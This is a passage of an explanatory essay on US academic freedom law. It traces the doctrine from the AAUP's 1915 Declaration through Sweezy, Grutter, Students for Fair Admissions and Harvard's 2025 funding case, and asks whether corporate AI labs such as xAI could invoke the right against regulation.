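# Institutional academic freedom and whether corporate AI labs can claim it

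## What academic freedom is and why AI companies enter the question

Academic freedom is the principle that people who research and teach should answer to the standards of their discipline, not to the wishes of a government, donor or employer. Individual academic freedom is a scholar's freedom to research, publish and teach by those standards without interference from the state or the university that employs them. Institutional academic freedom, or university autonomy, is a university's freedom to make its own academic decisions without government interference. The two are usually compatible, but they conflict when a university overrules one of its own professors and then asks a court not to intervene.

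Much of the research on advanced artificial intelligence now happens in companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ scientists, run experiments and publish some of what they find, and lawmakers have begun to limit them to protect public safety. A company might respond that it is doing science, and that the state should no more direct its research than a physics department's. The strength of that argument depends on why professors wanted academic freedom and what forms it later took in law.

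### The bargain of 1915 and 1940

American professors borrowed the idea of academic freedom from Germany, where *Lehrfreiheit* was the professor's freedom to teach and do research and *Lernfreiheit* was the student's freedom to choose a course of study. Emilie Kraft writes in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment Encyclopedia that American professors wanted this freedom after the Civil War, when universities turned from training clergymen to preparing students for jobs in government and business. The professors sought control over research and curriculum, which trustees and administrators had held until then.

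In 1915 the newly founded American Association of University Professors (AAUP) asked a committee of fifteen, led by the Columbia economist Edwin Seligman, to report on academic freedom. Within the year, the committee received eleven complaints about dismissed professors, groups of professors who had lost or left their posts together, and a dismissed university president. Its report, the *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*, is still the starting point for American discussions of the subject.

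The committee saw several threats to academic freedom. At private universities, economists who questioned business practices were at risk because trustees tended to be men with large business interests, and donors and most parents came from the same prosperous class. State universities depended on the legislature for money, and professors there could instead face pressure over opinions that seemed too conservative. The committee considered public opinion the most serious difficulty, because people in a democracy tend to think alike and to distrust anyone who doesn't. It treated the state as one of several threats and wrote at greater length about the employer.

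Its answer depended on an institution's purpose. Some schools exist to spread the views of whoever pays for them, such as a church's doctrine, socialism or a manufacturer's belief in protective tariffs. The committee called these schools proprietary and asked only that they not "sail under false colors". In the committee's view, a university that appeals to the public for money and moral support holds a public trust, and its trustees have no moral right to bind a professor's reason or conscience. The committee compared professors with federal judges, whom a president appoints but cannot tell how to rule. Trustees who restrict their professors turn the university into a proprietary institution with no claim on public support. A company that vets its researchers' papers for commercial harm looks proprietary by this test, though the committee was writing about colleges, not industrial laboratories.

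In return for this freedom, the committee wrote, professors had to work in the spirit of a scientific inquirer and reach their conclusions through competent, patient and sincere inquiry. Fellow professors would judge whether a scholar had met that standard, because trustees lacked the competence to do so and might have other motives. The committee warned that if the profession did not remove its incompetent members, outsiders would. It claimed freedom for the profession as a whole and said expressly that it was not claiming an absolute freedom for individual scholars to say what they liked. The public would get new knowledge, honest teaching, and expert advice that legislators could trust because nobody had paid to influence it.

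The 1915 committee named freedom of research as the first element of academic freedom, but devoted its report to teaching and public speech because it judged that research was safe almost everywhere. This matters for AI because anyone who bases a right to research on the report can quote its call for "complete and unlimited freedom to pursue inquiry and publish its results", but will find little in it about research that could itself hurt people.

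Academic employers later agreed to terms with professors in the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, a joint text of the AAUP and the Association of American Colleges, which represented the institutions. The *Statement* starts from the premise that colleges serve the common good, not the interest of the individual teacher or the institution. Teachers get full freedom in research and in publishing the results, provided they perform their other academic duties, but research for money requires an understanding with the institution. After a probation of at most seven years, they also get tenure, a permanent post that the university can end only for adequate cause. The *Statement* counts as a "teacher" any investigator attached to an academic institution, even one with no teaching duties. This definition covers a full-time university scientist but not a scientist doing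 identical work at a company.

### Norm, contract and constitutional right

People use "academic freedom" to mean a professional norm, a contract term or a constitutional right, and an argument that works for one often fails for the others.

The 1940 Statement is a norm with no legal force of its own, although judges consult it when they need to know what academics mean by "academic freedom". More than 250 scholarly and professional organisations have endorsed it, according to the AAUP's *Academic Freedom and the Law* (2023), a legal outline for faculty members. A university that violates it may face an AAUP investigation and a damaged reputation among academics.

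The norm can become legally enforceable when a university writes it into a faculty handbook or a letter of appointment, because courts sometimes treat such documents as binding contracts. In 2014 John McAdams, a professor at Marquette, a private university in Wisconsin, criticised a graduate instructor by name on his personal blog. The instructor then received harassing messages from strangers. Marquette suspended McAdams and demanded an apology as a condition of his return. In 2018 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the university had broken its contract with him, which guaranteed academic freedom, and ordered it to reinstate him. An AI company could make its researchers the same promise, and they could then hold the company to it. The promise would not bind a legislature, because the legislature would not be a party to the contract.

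The constitutional right is the least settled of the three. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech but does not mention academic freedom, which the Supreme Court began to protect only in the 1950s and 1960s, in cases about anti-communist investigations and loyalty oaths. The Court has never listed it as a separate right, as MTSU points out, and judges have not agreed on a test for it. *Academic Freedom as a Constitutional Right* (Gilbertson, 2026), a survey by a lawyer for the State University of New York, also found no stable or widely accepted framework. Even the AAUP's lawyers leave open whether academic freedom is a right in itself or just the way free speech applies in a university.

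That open question matters to AI companies because they already have freedom of speech. If academic freedom is only free speech as it applies on campus, a company gains little by claiming it. If it is a distinct right to conduct research without official direction, the company would gain a new protection, but it would first have to explain why a right that courts developed for universities should apply to a business.

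### What a constitutional claim has to get past

In the United States, constitutional rights bind government bodies, not private employers, under what lawyers call the state action rule. A private university therefore ordinarily cannot violate a professor's First Amendment rights, though a public one can. The rule has narrow exceptions. In 1996, a federal court in Tennessee ruled that Vanderbilt, a private university, might count as a state actor because it had run radiation experiments with the state government in the 1940s.

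The rule restricts whom one can sue, but private institutions can still sue the government. Harvard, a private university, sued the federal government for freezing its research funds and demanding changes to its curriculum and governance. Gilbertson reports that Harvard won in the trial court and the government appealed. A company's private status therefore does not prevent it from asserting a constitutional right against the state, though it does prevent the company's researchers from asserting one against the company.

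The kind of government measure matters too. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing scheme that blocks expression before publication rather than penalising it afterwards, and US courts start from a strong presumption against it. A general law applies to everyone in a given position and does not target ideas or scholarship. Academic freedom does not exempt a chemistry professor from the fire code or the rules on toxic waste, for example. Many disputes over AI rules will depend on which description fits. Requiring every large developer to report accidents looks like a general law, while requiring a developer to get a licence before releasing a model looks more like a prior restraint, if releasing a model counts as expression at all.

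Courts then choose a level of scrutiny, that is, how good a justification they will demand from the government, and the choice often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels for laws that make companies disclose things:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law regulates speech by its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive.
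- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The government's interest need only be substantial, but the law must directly advance it and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, which takes its name from a 1985 Supreme Court case, covers compelled disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The disclosure must bear a reasonable relation to a substantial interest and must not be unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

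A law that touches neither speech nor any other fundamental right faces only rational-basis review, under which almost any sensible public purpose is enough to justify it. Academic freedom could make the most difference to an AI company facing such a law. If training a model is conduct and not speech, the company would need a right other than free speech, such as a right to do research, for a court to apply a more demanding test.

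### The companies and the limits they face

A corporate AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops advanced AI systems and directs the researchers it employs. Unlike in a university department, managers choose the projects, and the company can approve, delay or block a paper.

The safety restrictions now in force on such labs are fairly mild. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable, or "frontier", systems (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California, for example, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. Stronger measures would include requiring a licence to train or release a system, or banning release outright.

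In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to freeze frontier AI development, citing the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026). Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, also cites bioweapons in its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Although the plaintiffs are private, a court order to stop development would be a government act, and the companies could raise constitutional objections to it.

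### What AI companies have argued so far

No corporate AI lab appears to have pleaded academic freedom in court. The closest examples are from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has sued two states. In California, it challenged a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, relying on due process, free speech and the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. In March 2026 he refused to suspend the law, but cautioned that xAI might still win. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that the appeal court's ruling could reach well beyond training data. Sokhansanj noted in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries and had not sued.

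In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law that requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (JURIST, 2026) counts six constitutional claims, most of them about free speech and equal protection. xAI's arguments in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) resemble a claim to academic freedom, though the complaint doesn't use the term. xAI describes AI as a means of discovering and transmitting knowledge, and argues that developers make value judgments at every stage, from choosing training data to setting guardrails on the finished model. It also argues that Colorado would force it to give up its "disinterested pursuit of truth".

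The professors of 1915 also valued disinterestedness, by which they meant independence from whoever funds the work. xAI's lawyers, who were writing for the funder, used it to mean independence from Colorado's views on racial justice.

Free speech is a better established argument than academic freedom, which is probably why xAI's lawyers used it. It fits a disclosure rule well, but it fits much less well with a limit on training or a court-ordered freeze, where a company would have the most reason to try academic freedom. Litigation over that claim seems likely but has not begun, so for now the question is one of principle.

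Anyone making such a claim has to specify who holds the right, against whom, and over which activity. The holder could be the company, claiming the autonomy of a university, or the researcher, claiming the freedom of a professor. A researcher whose employer blocks a paper has a grievance against the company, against which the Constitution offers no protection, while a company that faces a licensing law has a grievance against the state. The activity could be writing a paper, running an experiment, training a model, releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or selling access to it. Publishing a paper on how a model works is close to what the AAUP set out to protect, and selling subscriptions to the same model is far from it. Training falls somewhere in between because the company uses it both to learn what a new system can do and to make the product.

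## The view that universities hold the right

A company that claims a university's autonomy must first show that universities have a constitutional right to it. The main evidence is a line of Supreme Court cases that began with a dispute over a 1954 lecture and later concerned grades and admissions. The Georgetown law professor J. Peter Byrne, in *Constitutional Academic Freedom After Grutter* (2006), describes the right as "some autonomy for university decision making on matters of core academic concern". He reads the First Amendment as protecting the university as a self-governing body, and thinks professors benefit mainly because their university is free.

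### Sweezy and the four freedoms

Paul Sweezy was a Marxist economist and magazine editor. The faculty who taught the humanities course at the University of New Hampshire had invited him to lecture three years running. In 1953 the state legislature told the attorney general to find out whether any "subversive persons" were in New Hampshire, a term the state's courts read to include people who did not know they were helping a revolution.

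The attorney general questioned Sweezy twice in 1954. Sweezy answered most of the questions, denied that he had ever belonged to the Communist Party, and swore that he did not advocate violent overthrow of the government. He refused to discuss the Progressive Party, a lawful party that had run a candidate for president in 1948, or the lecture he had given that March to a class of 100 students. The attorney general had asked what the lecture was about, whether Sweezy had advocated Marxism in it, and whether he had told the students that socialism was inevitable in America. A state judge held Sweezy in contempt and ordered him jailed until he answered. New Hampshire's highest court upheld the order. It conceded that the questions interfered with Sweezy's right to lecture, but thought the state's interest in protecting itself from violent overthrow mattered more.

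In *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957) the US Supreme Court ruled for Sweezy by six votes to two, but the six did not agree on why. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of them, called the need for freedom in American universities "almost self-evident" and found that the state had invaded Sweezy's academic freedom and political expression. But he decided the case on due process rather than academic freedom. The attorney general's mandate was so vague that nobody could tell whether the legislature wanted these particular questions answered, so jailing Sweezy for not answering them denied him due process. Byrne calls these grounds "narrow and odd".

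Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by Justice John Harlan, did decide the case on the freedom of universities. He treated the questions as if the whole legislature had asked them. He then weighed the harm of government intrusion into a university's intellectual life against the state's reasons for suspecting the lecture. The state cited Sweezy's socialism, his links to groups on official lists, and an article he had co-written that condemned Soviet violence less than capitalist violence. Frankfurter found these reasons grossly inadequate. He wrote that political power must stay out of a university's intellectual life "except for reasons that are exigent and obviously compelling".

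He took his definition of what the state must stay out of from a statement by scholars at the universities of Cape Town and the Witwatersrand in South Africa, who were resisting their government's plans for racial segregation. They had listed "the four essential freedoms" of a university, which are to determine for itself, on academic grounds, who teaches, what they teach, how they teach it and which students it admits. American judges have quoted the list ever since.

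Research is not on the list. The omission makes sense in a statement about who could study at a university, but it makes Frankfurter's opinion a weaker basis for a right to do science. The surrounding text offers more support. Frankfurter wrote that progress in the natural sciences is not confined to the laboratory and that insight into nature starts with hypothesis and speculation. But he was discussing subjects such as economics, law and anthropology when he said that inquiry must remain "as unfettered as possible". The South African scholars came closer to supporting such a right. They described observation and experiment as conditions for scientific knowledge, and said a university's business was to provide an atmosphere that favours "speculation, experiment and creation".

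A lawyer could fairly argue that the four freedoms presuppose research, since a university that chooses its professors also chooses its researchers. But according to the same South African passage, a university betrays its nature if it becomes the tool of the church, the state "or any sectional interest", and a company's shareholders look very much like such an interest.

*Sweezy* is also an odd foundation for an institutional right, because the university was not a party to the case. The Court ruled for a visiting lecturer, and the state court had expressly declined to rely on New Hampshire's interest in running its own university. Supporters of an individual right can also cite *Sweezy*, along with *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), which struck down New York's rules against "subversive" teachers.

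### How autonomy became a reason to defer

The next three cases gave the institutional reading more substance. In each, a rejected applicant or a dismissed student sued a public university, and the justices had to decide how far to trust the university's judgment.

The medical school of the University of California at Davis reserved 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants. Allan Bakke, a white applicant whom it had rejected twice, sued. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), four justices would have struck the programme down under a civil rights statute and four would have upheld it, so Justice Lewis Powell's vote decided the case. Powell quoted Frankfurter's four freedoms and reasoned that a university's freedom to make educational judgments includes choosing its students. He concluded that the First Amendment supported the goal of a diverse student body, and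 that a school could pursue it by counting race as one factor among many. He rejected the fixed quota, and Bakke was admitted.

Davis also defended the programme as a remedy for discrimination in society at large. Powell rejected this argument, saying that a medical faculty's mission is education and that it had neither the authority nor the competence to make findings about society's wrongs. The school could claim special respect for its judgments about how students learn, but not about social justice.

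*Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985) concerned a student's dismissal from a six-year programme that combined undergraduate and medical degrees. Scott Ewing failed a national examination that students had to pass before their final two years, with the lowest score in the programme's history. The university dismissed him without letting him retake the test, though it had routinely let others do so. Ewing argued that the dismissal was arbitrary enough to violate due process.

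The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. Justice John Paul Stevens assumed that Ewing had a right to protection from arbitrary dismissal, but wrote that judges reviewing a genuinely academic decision should show "great respect for the faculty's professional judgment". They may override the decision only if it departs so far from accepted academic norms that the people responsible cannot have exercised professional judgment. Michigan easily met this standard because a review board had examined Ewing's whole record, voted unanimously to drop him, heard his appeal in person and voted the same way again.

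Stevens justified this restraint on the grounds that judges are badly placed to assess a student's record and have a responsibility to safeguard academic freedom. In a footnote he explained that academic freedom thrives on the free exchange of ideas among teachers and students and also, "somewhat inconsistently", on the academy's power to make its own decisions. If a dean overrules a professor's grade and the dispute goes to court, the professor can claim the free exchange of ideas and the dean can claim the academy's autonomy. Stevens did not say which should win, and he didn't need to, because Ewing was challenging a decision that the faculty itself had made.

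Deference mattered most in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003). The University of Michigan Law School had rejected Barbara Grutter, a white applicant with good grades. Its admissions policy counted race among other factors to enrol a "critical mass" of minority students. A faculty committee had drafted the policy, and the full faculty had adopted it unanimously. Racial classifications by government bodies face strict scrutiny, and Byrne points out that the school's chances looked poor. In the Court's cases since 1989, the only compelling interest the justices had identified was remedying specific past discrimination, and the law school was not offering that defence.

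Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a majority of five, accepted the educational benefits of diversity as a compelling interest. She presumed the school's good faith and deferred to its judgment that diversity was essential to its mission. She did not require the kind of proof that a city would have needed to show a pattern of discrimination. The deference had limits even then. On the same day, the Court struck down Michigan's undergraduate admissions system, which automatically gave 20 points to every applicant from certain minorities.

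Byrne tests the importance of academic freedom by imagining the same policy at a city council or a fire department. He thinks the plaintiffs would probably have won, because the precedents against racial preferences were firmly established and only the university's special status could overcome them. A later case supports him. In 2007 the Court ruled against school districts in Seattle and Louisville that used race to assign pupils, and Chief Justice John Roberts explained that *Grutter* had relied on considerations unique to higher education. The benefits of learning in a racially mixed classroom are presumably no smaller at 16 than at 23, so the kind of institution seems to have mattered a good deal.

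O'Connor was more cautious than Byrne would have liked. As he acknowledges, her strongest statements about university autonomy are quotations from Powell, and she also relied on briefs from business executives and military leaders who valued diversity for their own reasons. Some scholars doubted that she had recognised a right at all, including Richard Hiers, who called institutional academic freedom a "constitutional misconception" in the title of a 2004 article.

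A more serious difficulty with using these cases against a regulator is that the university was the defendant in *Bakke*, *Ewing* and *Grutter*, and autonomy served as a reason to uphold what it had done to somebody else. An AI company would need autonomy to be a right that defeats a statute. Byrne believed in 2006 that it could be. He argued that state bans on racial preferences in admissions must be unconstitutional, because voters could not take away a choice that *Grutter* had protected under the First Amendment.

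Michigan's voters passed such a ban that November. The state's universities asked to postpone it until the end of the admissions season, partly on First Amendment grounds, and in December a federal appeals court refused in *Coalition to Defend Affirmative Action v. Granholm*. The judges thought *Grutter* let a university cite its academic interests to justify a policy it had chosen, but didn't give it a right to keep the policy after the state had forbidden it. In 2014 the Supreme Court upheld the ban against a challenge under the equal protection clause.

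A public university is part of the state, so it is hard for it to claim a right to resist the state's own constitution. Private universities have a stronger claim. But no Supreme Court majority opinion appears to have relied on a university's own academic freedom to strike down a government measure, and the Court rejected First Amendment claims by a university in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990) and by law schools in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006).

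### What Students for Fair Admissions took away

Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes racial preferences, sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2014. Harvard is private, but it accepts federal money, so the Supreme Court applied the same equal protection standard to both. In June 2023 the justices ruled 6–2 against Harvard and 6–3 against North Carolina.

Harvard had defended its admissions policy by citing goals such as training future leaders, preparing graduates for a diverse society and producing new knowledge from diverse outlooks. Roberts, writing for the majority, called these goals commendable but too vague for strict scrutiny. He asked how a court could know when leaders had enough training, or whether anyone was developing "new knowledge". He also found the racial categories crude, since "Asian" lumped together people from very different places, and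 found that neither university could say when it would stop using race.

Roberts wrote that the universities' main answer to these criticisms was essentially "trust us". He accepted that the Court traditionally defers to academic decisions, but held that it does so only within constitutional limits. A university that classifies people by race must give reasons that judges can measure and test. O'Connor had taken the law school's word for the value of diversity, and the Court would no longer do that. The majority did not formally overrule *Grutter*, though Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a concurrence that it was overruled for all practical purposes.

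Universities kept a fair amount of this right after *Students for Fair Admissions*, which concerned racial classification. Roberts did not question *Ewing* or suggest that judges should start reviewing grades, tenure votes or reading lists. He also did not deny that the First Amendment protects a university's academic choices from political control. But when universities burden someone else's constitutional rights, they can no longer meet strict scrutiny just by asserting that they do.

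The ruling would not settle a dispute between a developer and a regulator, because the burden of justification would fall differently. Harvard had to justify its policy in 2023 because it was treating applicants differently by race. If a university or company challenged a statute, the government would have to justify the statute once the challenger had shown that it affected a protected freedom. Still, the case suggests that judges may not accept the production of knowledge as a sufficient justification. The Court asked how it could be measured, even though Harvard is as well established a producer of knowledge as any institution in the country.

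### Byrne's case for the university as the holder

These decisions leave room for a simpler theory, in which professors have the same free speech rights as everyone else and judges avoid academic disputes only because they are bad at resolving them. Byrne had been arguing against this theory since a 1989 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He thinks academic freedom is a separate First Amendment right with its own purposes, and that most of the confusion about it comes from trying to derive it from ordinary free speech law.

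Byrne starts from the difference between scholarly speech and public debate. In public debate, the government may not favor good arguments over bad ones, and expertise gives no one a greater right to speak. But a university must judge the content of speech to function. It rejects weak dissertations, denies tenure to professors whose work is poor, and leaves astrology out of the astronomy course. The First Amendment would normally forbid a government body to make such judgments. Byrne concludes that a constitutional right for universities has to protect their ability to make them, and cannot just be the sum of their members' individual free speech claims.

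Byrne would leave academic judgments to universities partly because they require expertise, which was also part of the 1915 committee's reason for keeping trustees from judging scholarship. A judge who decided each professor's complaint afresh would replace peer review with an amateur's opinion. The institutional right therefore creates a presumption against judges' involvement when a professor brings a free speech claim against the university, a drawback Byrne openly accepts.

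Byrne also relies on disinterested inquiry, which the 1915 committee had expected of professors in return for their freedom. Advertisers and campaigners have no such duty but still get ordinary free speech protection. Byrne thinks academic work earns extra protection because it combines freedom with rigour and accountability, and because this combination is unusually good at finding things out.

The remaining reason is that universities prepare students for citizenship. Students who see people argue from evidence, change their minds and tolerate dissent learn habits that a democracy needs. Warren had made a similar point in *Sweezy* when he wrote of the vital role that "those who guide and train our youth" play in a democracy. Of the reasons given, this one provides the least support for a claim by an organisation with no students.

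All these reasons support a narrow right, which is what Byrne wants. He writes that it does not protect most of what universities do, and that the government may regulate those activities as it would anyone else's. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, law schools invoked academic freedom in a dispute over military recruiters on campus. Byrne thought they were wrong on the merits and were endangering the basic right by stretching it. But he argued that states could not enact the Academic Bill of Rights, a proposal at the time to promote a balance of viewpoints in teaching and hiring, because it would take the evaluation of scholarship away from the faculty.

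The obvious objection to giving the right to "the university" is that its trustees may end up holding it, and the professors of 1915 wanted protection from trustees. Expertise and disinterestedness are qualities of scholars, and a governing board of lawyers and financiers may have neither. Byrne replies that the right mainly protects the values and practices of academic freedom that the profession had already built, especially faculty control of scholarship and curriculum. He cites the AAUP's long-held view that an institution that denies academic freedom to its own members is not truly a university. On that account, a university's autonomy from the state depends on the freedom of the people who work there. This answer is persuasive in principle, but no court has yet explicitly made that freedom a condition of autonomy.

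### Harvard's research money

In 2025 the federal government tried something close to what Byrne had warned about. On April 11 three agencies sent Harvard a list of conditions for keeping its federal funding. The conditions included an outside audit of the viewpoints of students, faculty and staff, and a mix of viewpoints in every department. Where a department fell short, Harvard would have to hire or admit a "critical mass" of people, a phrase the Michigan law school had once used for minority students, to correct it. Harvard would also have to close its diversity programmes and reduce the power of professors whom the agencies considered "more committed to activism than scholarship". The government would judge compliance until at least the end of 2028.

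Harvard refused on April 14. Within hours, a federal task force on antisemitism froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts. Agencies then terminated more than 950 research projects, including work on tuberculosis, Lou Gehrig's disease and the radiation astronauts would face on a flight around the moon. Harvard sued, and so did the AAUP and several unions.

In *Memorandum and Order* (2025), Judge Allison Burroughs ruled on September 3 that the government had retaliated against Harvard for exercising its First Amendment rights. A plaintiff alleging retaliation must show that it did something the First Amendment protects, that the government then took adverse action against it, and that the protected conduct was a substantial or motivating reason. The government did not dispute that the freeze and the terminations were adverse actions, or that filing a lawsuit is protected. It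 argued that the April 11 letter was an offer in a negotiation, and that turning down an offer is a legal act that expresses no message.

Burroughs disagreed because Harvard had explained its refusal as a defence of its academic independence. She cited *Sweezy*, *Bakke* and *Ewing* for the freedoms at stake, including a university's right to decide who teaches and what they teach. All three cases evidently still carried authority two years after *Students for Fair Admissions*, which Burroughs knew well because she had presided over Harvard's admissions trial.

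The government also argued that it had cut the money to fight antisemitism. Burroughs found that one of the letter's ten conditions concerned antisemitism, while six concerned ideology and teaching. In the two weeks between announcing a review of Harvard's funding on March 31 and freezing the money, the government had gathered no data on antisemitism at Harvard and had not weighed the value of any grant. She concluded that its sudden concern about antisemitism was arbitrary at best and a pretext at worst.

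Academic freedom also affected which legal test Judge Burroughs applied. The government wanted her to treat Harvard as a contractor, whose speech rights a court balances against the government's interest in efficient services. She found no binding authority for treating a private research university that way. She was especially unwilling to do so in a case about academic freedom, because the Supreme Court had left open whether academic speech deserves more protection than other speech by public employees. She added in a footnote that Harvard would also have won under the contractor test.

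When Burroughs quoted *Ewing*'s footnote, she mentioned both the exchange of ideas among teachers and students and the university's autonomy, but omitted the words "somewhat inconsistently". The omission was harmless in this case because Harvard and its professors wanted the same thing, and she found the professors at least as closely connected to the grants as Harvard was, since they had applied for the money and were named on the awards.

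In October 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts permanently barred the agencies from enforcing the freeze or withholding future grants in retaliation for protected speech (*Judgment*, 2025). Burroughs wrote of nearly $2.2 billion in grants, but Casey and Thanawala (2026), in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*, report that her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion.

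The government appealed, and three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on October 5, 2026. By then the government had changed its emphasis. Its lawyer, Michael Velchik, barely mentioned antisemitism, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). He argued that the terminated grants were contracts and that only the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money disputes with the government, could order payment. "There's no First Amendment right to money," he said. MTSU notes that Burroughs had kept the case partly on the basis of an August 2025 Supreme Court order in a dispute over National Institutes of Health grants. Velchik cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in the same order to argue that Burroughs should not have kept it.

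*3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* (Moody, 2026) reports that Velchik conceded that district courts can hear Harvard's First Amendment claims and disputed only their power to restore terminated grants. According to The Harvard Crimson, he also acknowledged that Harvard could legitimately object to government intrusion on its courses and curriculum. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, answered that the university wanted an order against future retaliation, not a refund. The judges sounded sceptical of the government. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) quotes Judge Sandra Lynch as saying "There was no investigation" and suggesting that the administration had wanted to avoid the law and the facts.

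The First Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If it decides the case on the question of which court may order payment, it may say little about academic freedom. If it upholds the First Amendment ruling, universities will have an appellate precedent in which their autonomy prevailed against the federal government, which *Bakke*, *Ewing* and *Grutter* did not give them.

Even that would be less useful to an AI company than it sounds. The government stopped Harvard's research, but on the retaliation claim Burroughs protected Harvard's lawsuit and its refusal to give up control of hiring, admissions and teaching. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, had publicly claimed more, saying that no government should dictate what private universities teach, whom they hire and admit, or "which areas of study and inquiry they can pursue". The retaliation ruling did not depend on that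 last item. So an agency that ended a tuberculosis grant because the science was weak would be in a very different position from one that ended it because Harvard had defied the president.

Any kind of speaker can also bring a retaliation claim. A company that lost a federal contract for criticising the government could bring one without invoking academic freedom. Academic freedom added to Harvard's case because the government was demanding control over the university's academic decisions.

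### Academic grounds and academic bodies

When universities won deference from the Supreme Court, they could usually show that a group of academics had made the decision for an academic reason. The reason had to be actually academic, a limit that goes back to *Sweezy*, where the four freedoms belong to a university that decides "on academic grounds". Powell applied the same limit in *Bakke* when he deferred to the medical school on education but not on societal discrimination.

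It also mattered who made the decision. *Ewing* protects the judgment of a faculty, and a review board at Michigan had studied Ewing's file and voted twice to dismiss him. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the school asked seven practising doctors to assess a medical student before it made its final decision to dismiss her. The Court held that she was not entitled to a formal hearing because her dismissal rested on an expert evaluation of her work rather than a finding of misconduct. In *Grutter*, a faculty committee wrote the admissions policy and the faculty adopted it unanimously.

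Harvard's funding case fits this pattern less neatly. Burroughs did not ask whether the faculty had voted to reject the government's terms, and the refusal came from the university's leadership. This is probably because Harvard wanted the government to stop dictating whom it hired and what it taught, and was not asking a judge to trust its treatment of a student or an applicant. Hiring and teaching were academic matters regardless of who rejected the terms. A university that seeks deference for its own decision has more to prove. Under Stevens's test, Michigan would have received no deference if it had dismissed Ewing because a donor disliked him, with no board and no review of his record.

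## The view that scholars hold the right, and what it gives a company's researchers

On a rival view, the right belongs to the scholars themselves. The AAUP holds this view, as do the law professors David Rabban of the University of Texas and Robert Post of Yale, with some variations. They think academic freedom protects the judgment of scholars who work by the standards of a discipline, and that a university can resist the state in its own name only as far as its scholars need it to. A company that relied on this theory would have to start from its researchers' freedom rather than its own autonomy, and the company itself decides whether to grant most of that freedom.

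### What a university borrows from its scholars

Princeton University used academic freedom to defend a ban on outside political campaigners. A campaigner claimed a right of access to the campus under New Jersey's constitution, and in *State v. Schmid* (1980) the state's highest court ruled against Princeton. The AAUP had also rejected Princeton's argument, although it has supported universities' claims in other cases. *Academic Freedom of Professors and Institutions* (Euben, 2002), a legal outline by the AAUP's counsel, quotes the association's brief, in which the AAUP argued that a university needs freedom from the state at certain points "in order to protect freedom in the university", and that Princeton was only protecting its property.

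Others have made the same distinction. Matthew Finkin, a law professor at Illinois, wrote in 1983 that it was "particularly perverse" to call a claim academic freedom when it grew out of property rights and did nothing for freedom inside the institution. Elizabeth Mertz argued in 1988 that universities have a special constitutional status only as defenders of individual academics. In 2002 George Washington University complained that zoning rules capping its student and staff numbers violated its academic freedom. A federal judge replied that no court had extended academic freedom that far, since the rules affected only those numbers and where students lived. An AI company that objected to the planning rules for a data centre on the same grounds would presumably get the same answer.

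Rabban accepts that universities also have a right to academic freedom. In a 1990 article, he limited it to educational functions, such as the four freedoms in *Sweezy*, and argued that it exists alongside the professor's right against trustees and administrators. In his book *Academic Freedom* (2024), he argues for a distinct First Amendment right that covers professors' expert speech, leaving their other opinions to ordinary free speech law.

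In *Democracy, Expertise, and Academic Freedom* (2012), Post, like Byrne, contrasts public debate, where the state may not rank opinions, with scholarship, which depends on ranking them. He would protect scholarship because citizens cannot judge their government's vaccine policy, for example, unless somebody produces reliable knowledge about vaccines. He calls this value "democratic competence" and thinks the First Amendment should stop the state from corrupting the disciplines that supply it.

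Post's theory and Byrne's give different answers when the people who run a university disagree with scholars in the relevant field. Byrne would usually keep judges out of the dispute, while Post's reasoning would protect whoever is exercising the discipline's judgment, which need not be the individual professor. The AAUP describes faculty academic freedom as a collective right as well as an individual one, because it depends on expertise and peer review, so a professor whose peers reject her work as incompetent has no academic freedom complaint.

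### The loyalty certificate and the state computer

Scholars on this side rely heavily on *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967). New York's state university took over the private University of Buffalo in 1962, which made Buffalo's staff state employees. They then had to sign a certificate that they were not Communists. Harry Keyishian, an English instructor, refused, and the university did not renew his one-year contract. He and four colleagues sued. The Supreme Court had upheld New York's rules for schoolteachers in 1952. Justice William Douglas dissented from that ruling, warning, as the AAUP recounts, that a frightened teacher would avoid any association that "stirs controversy".

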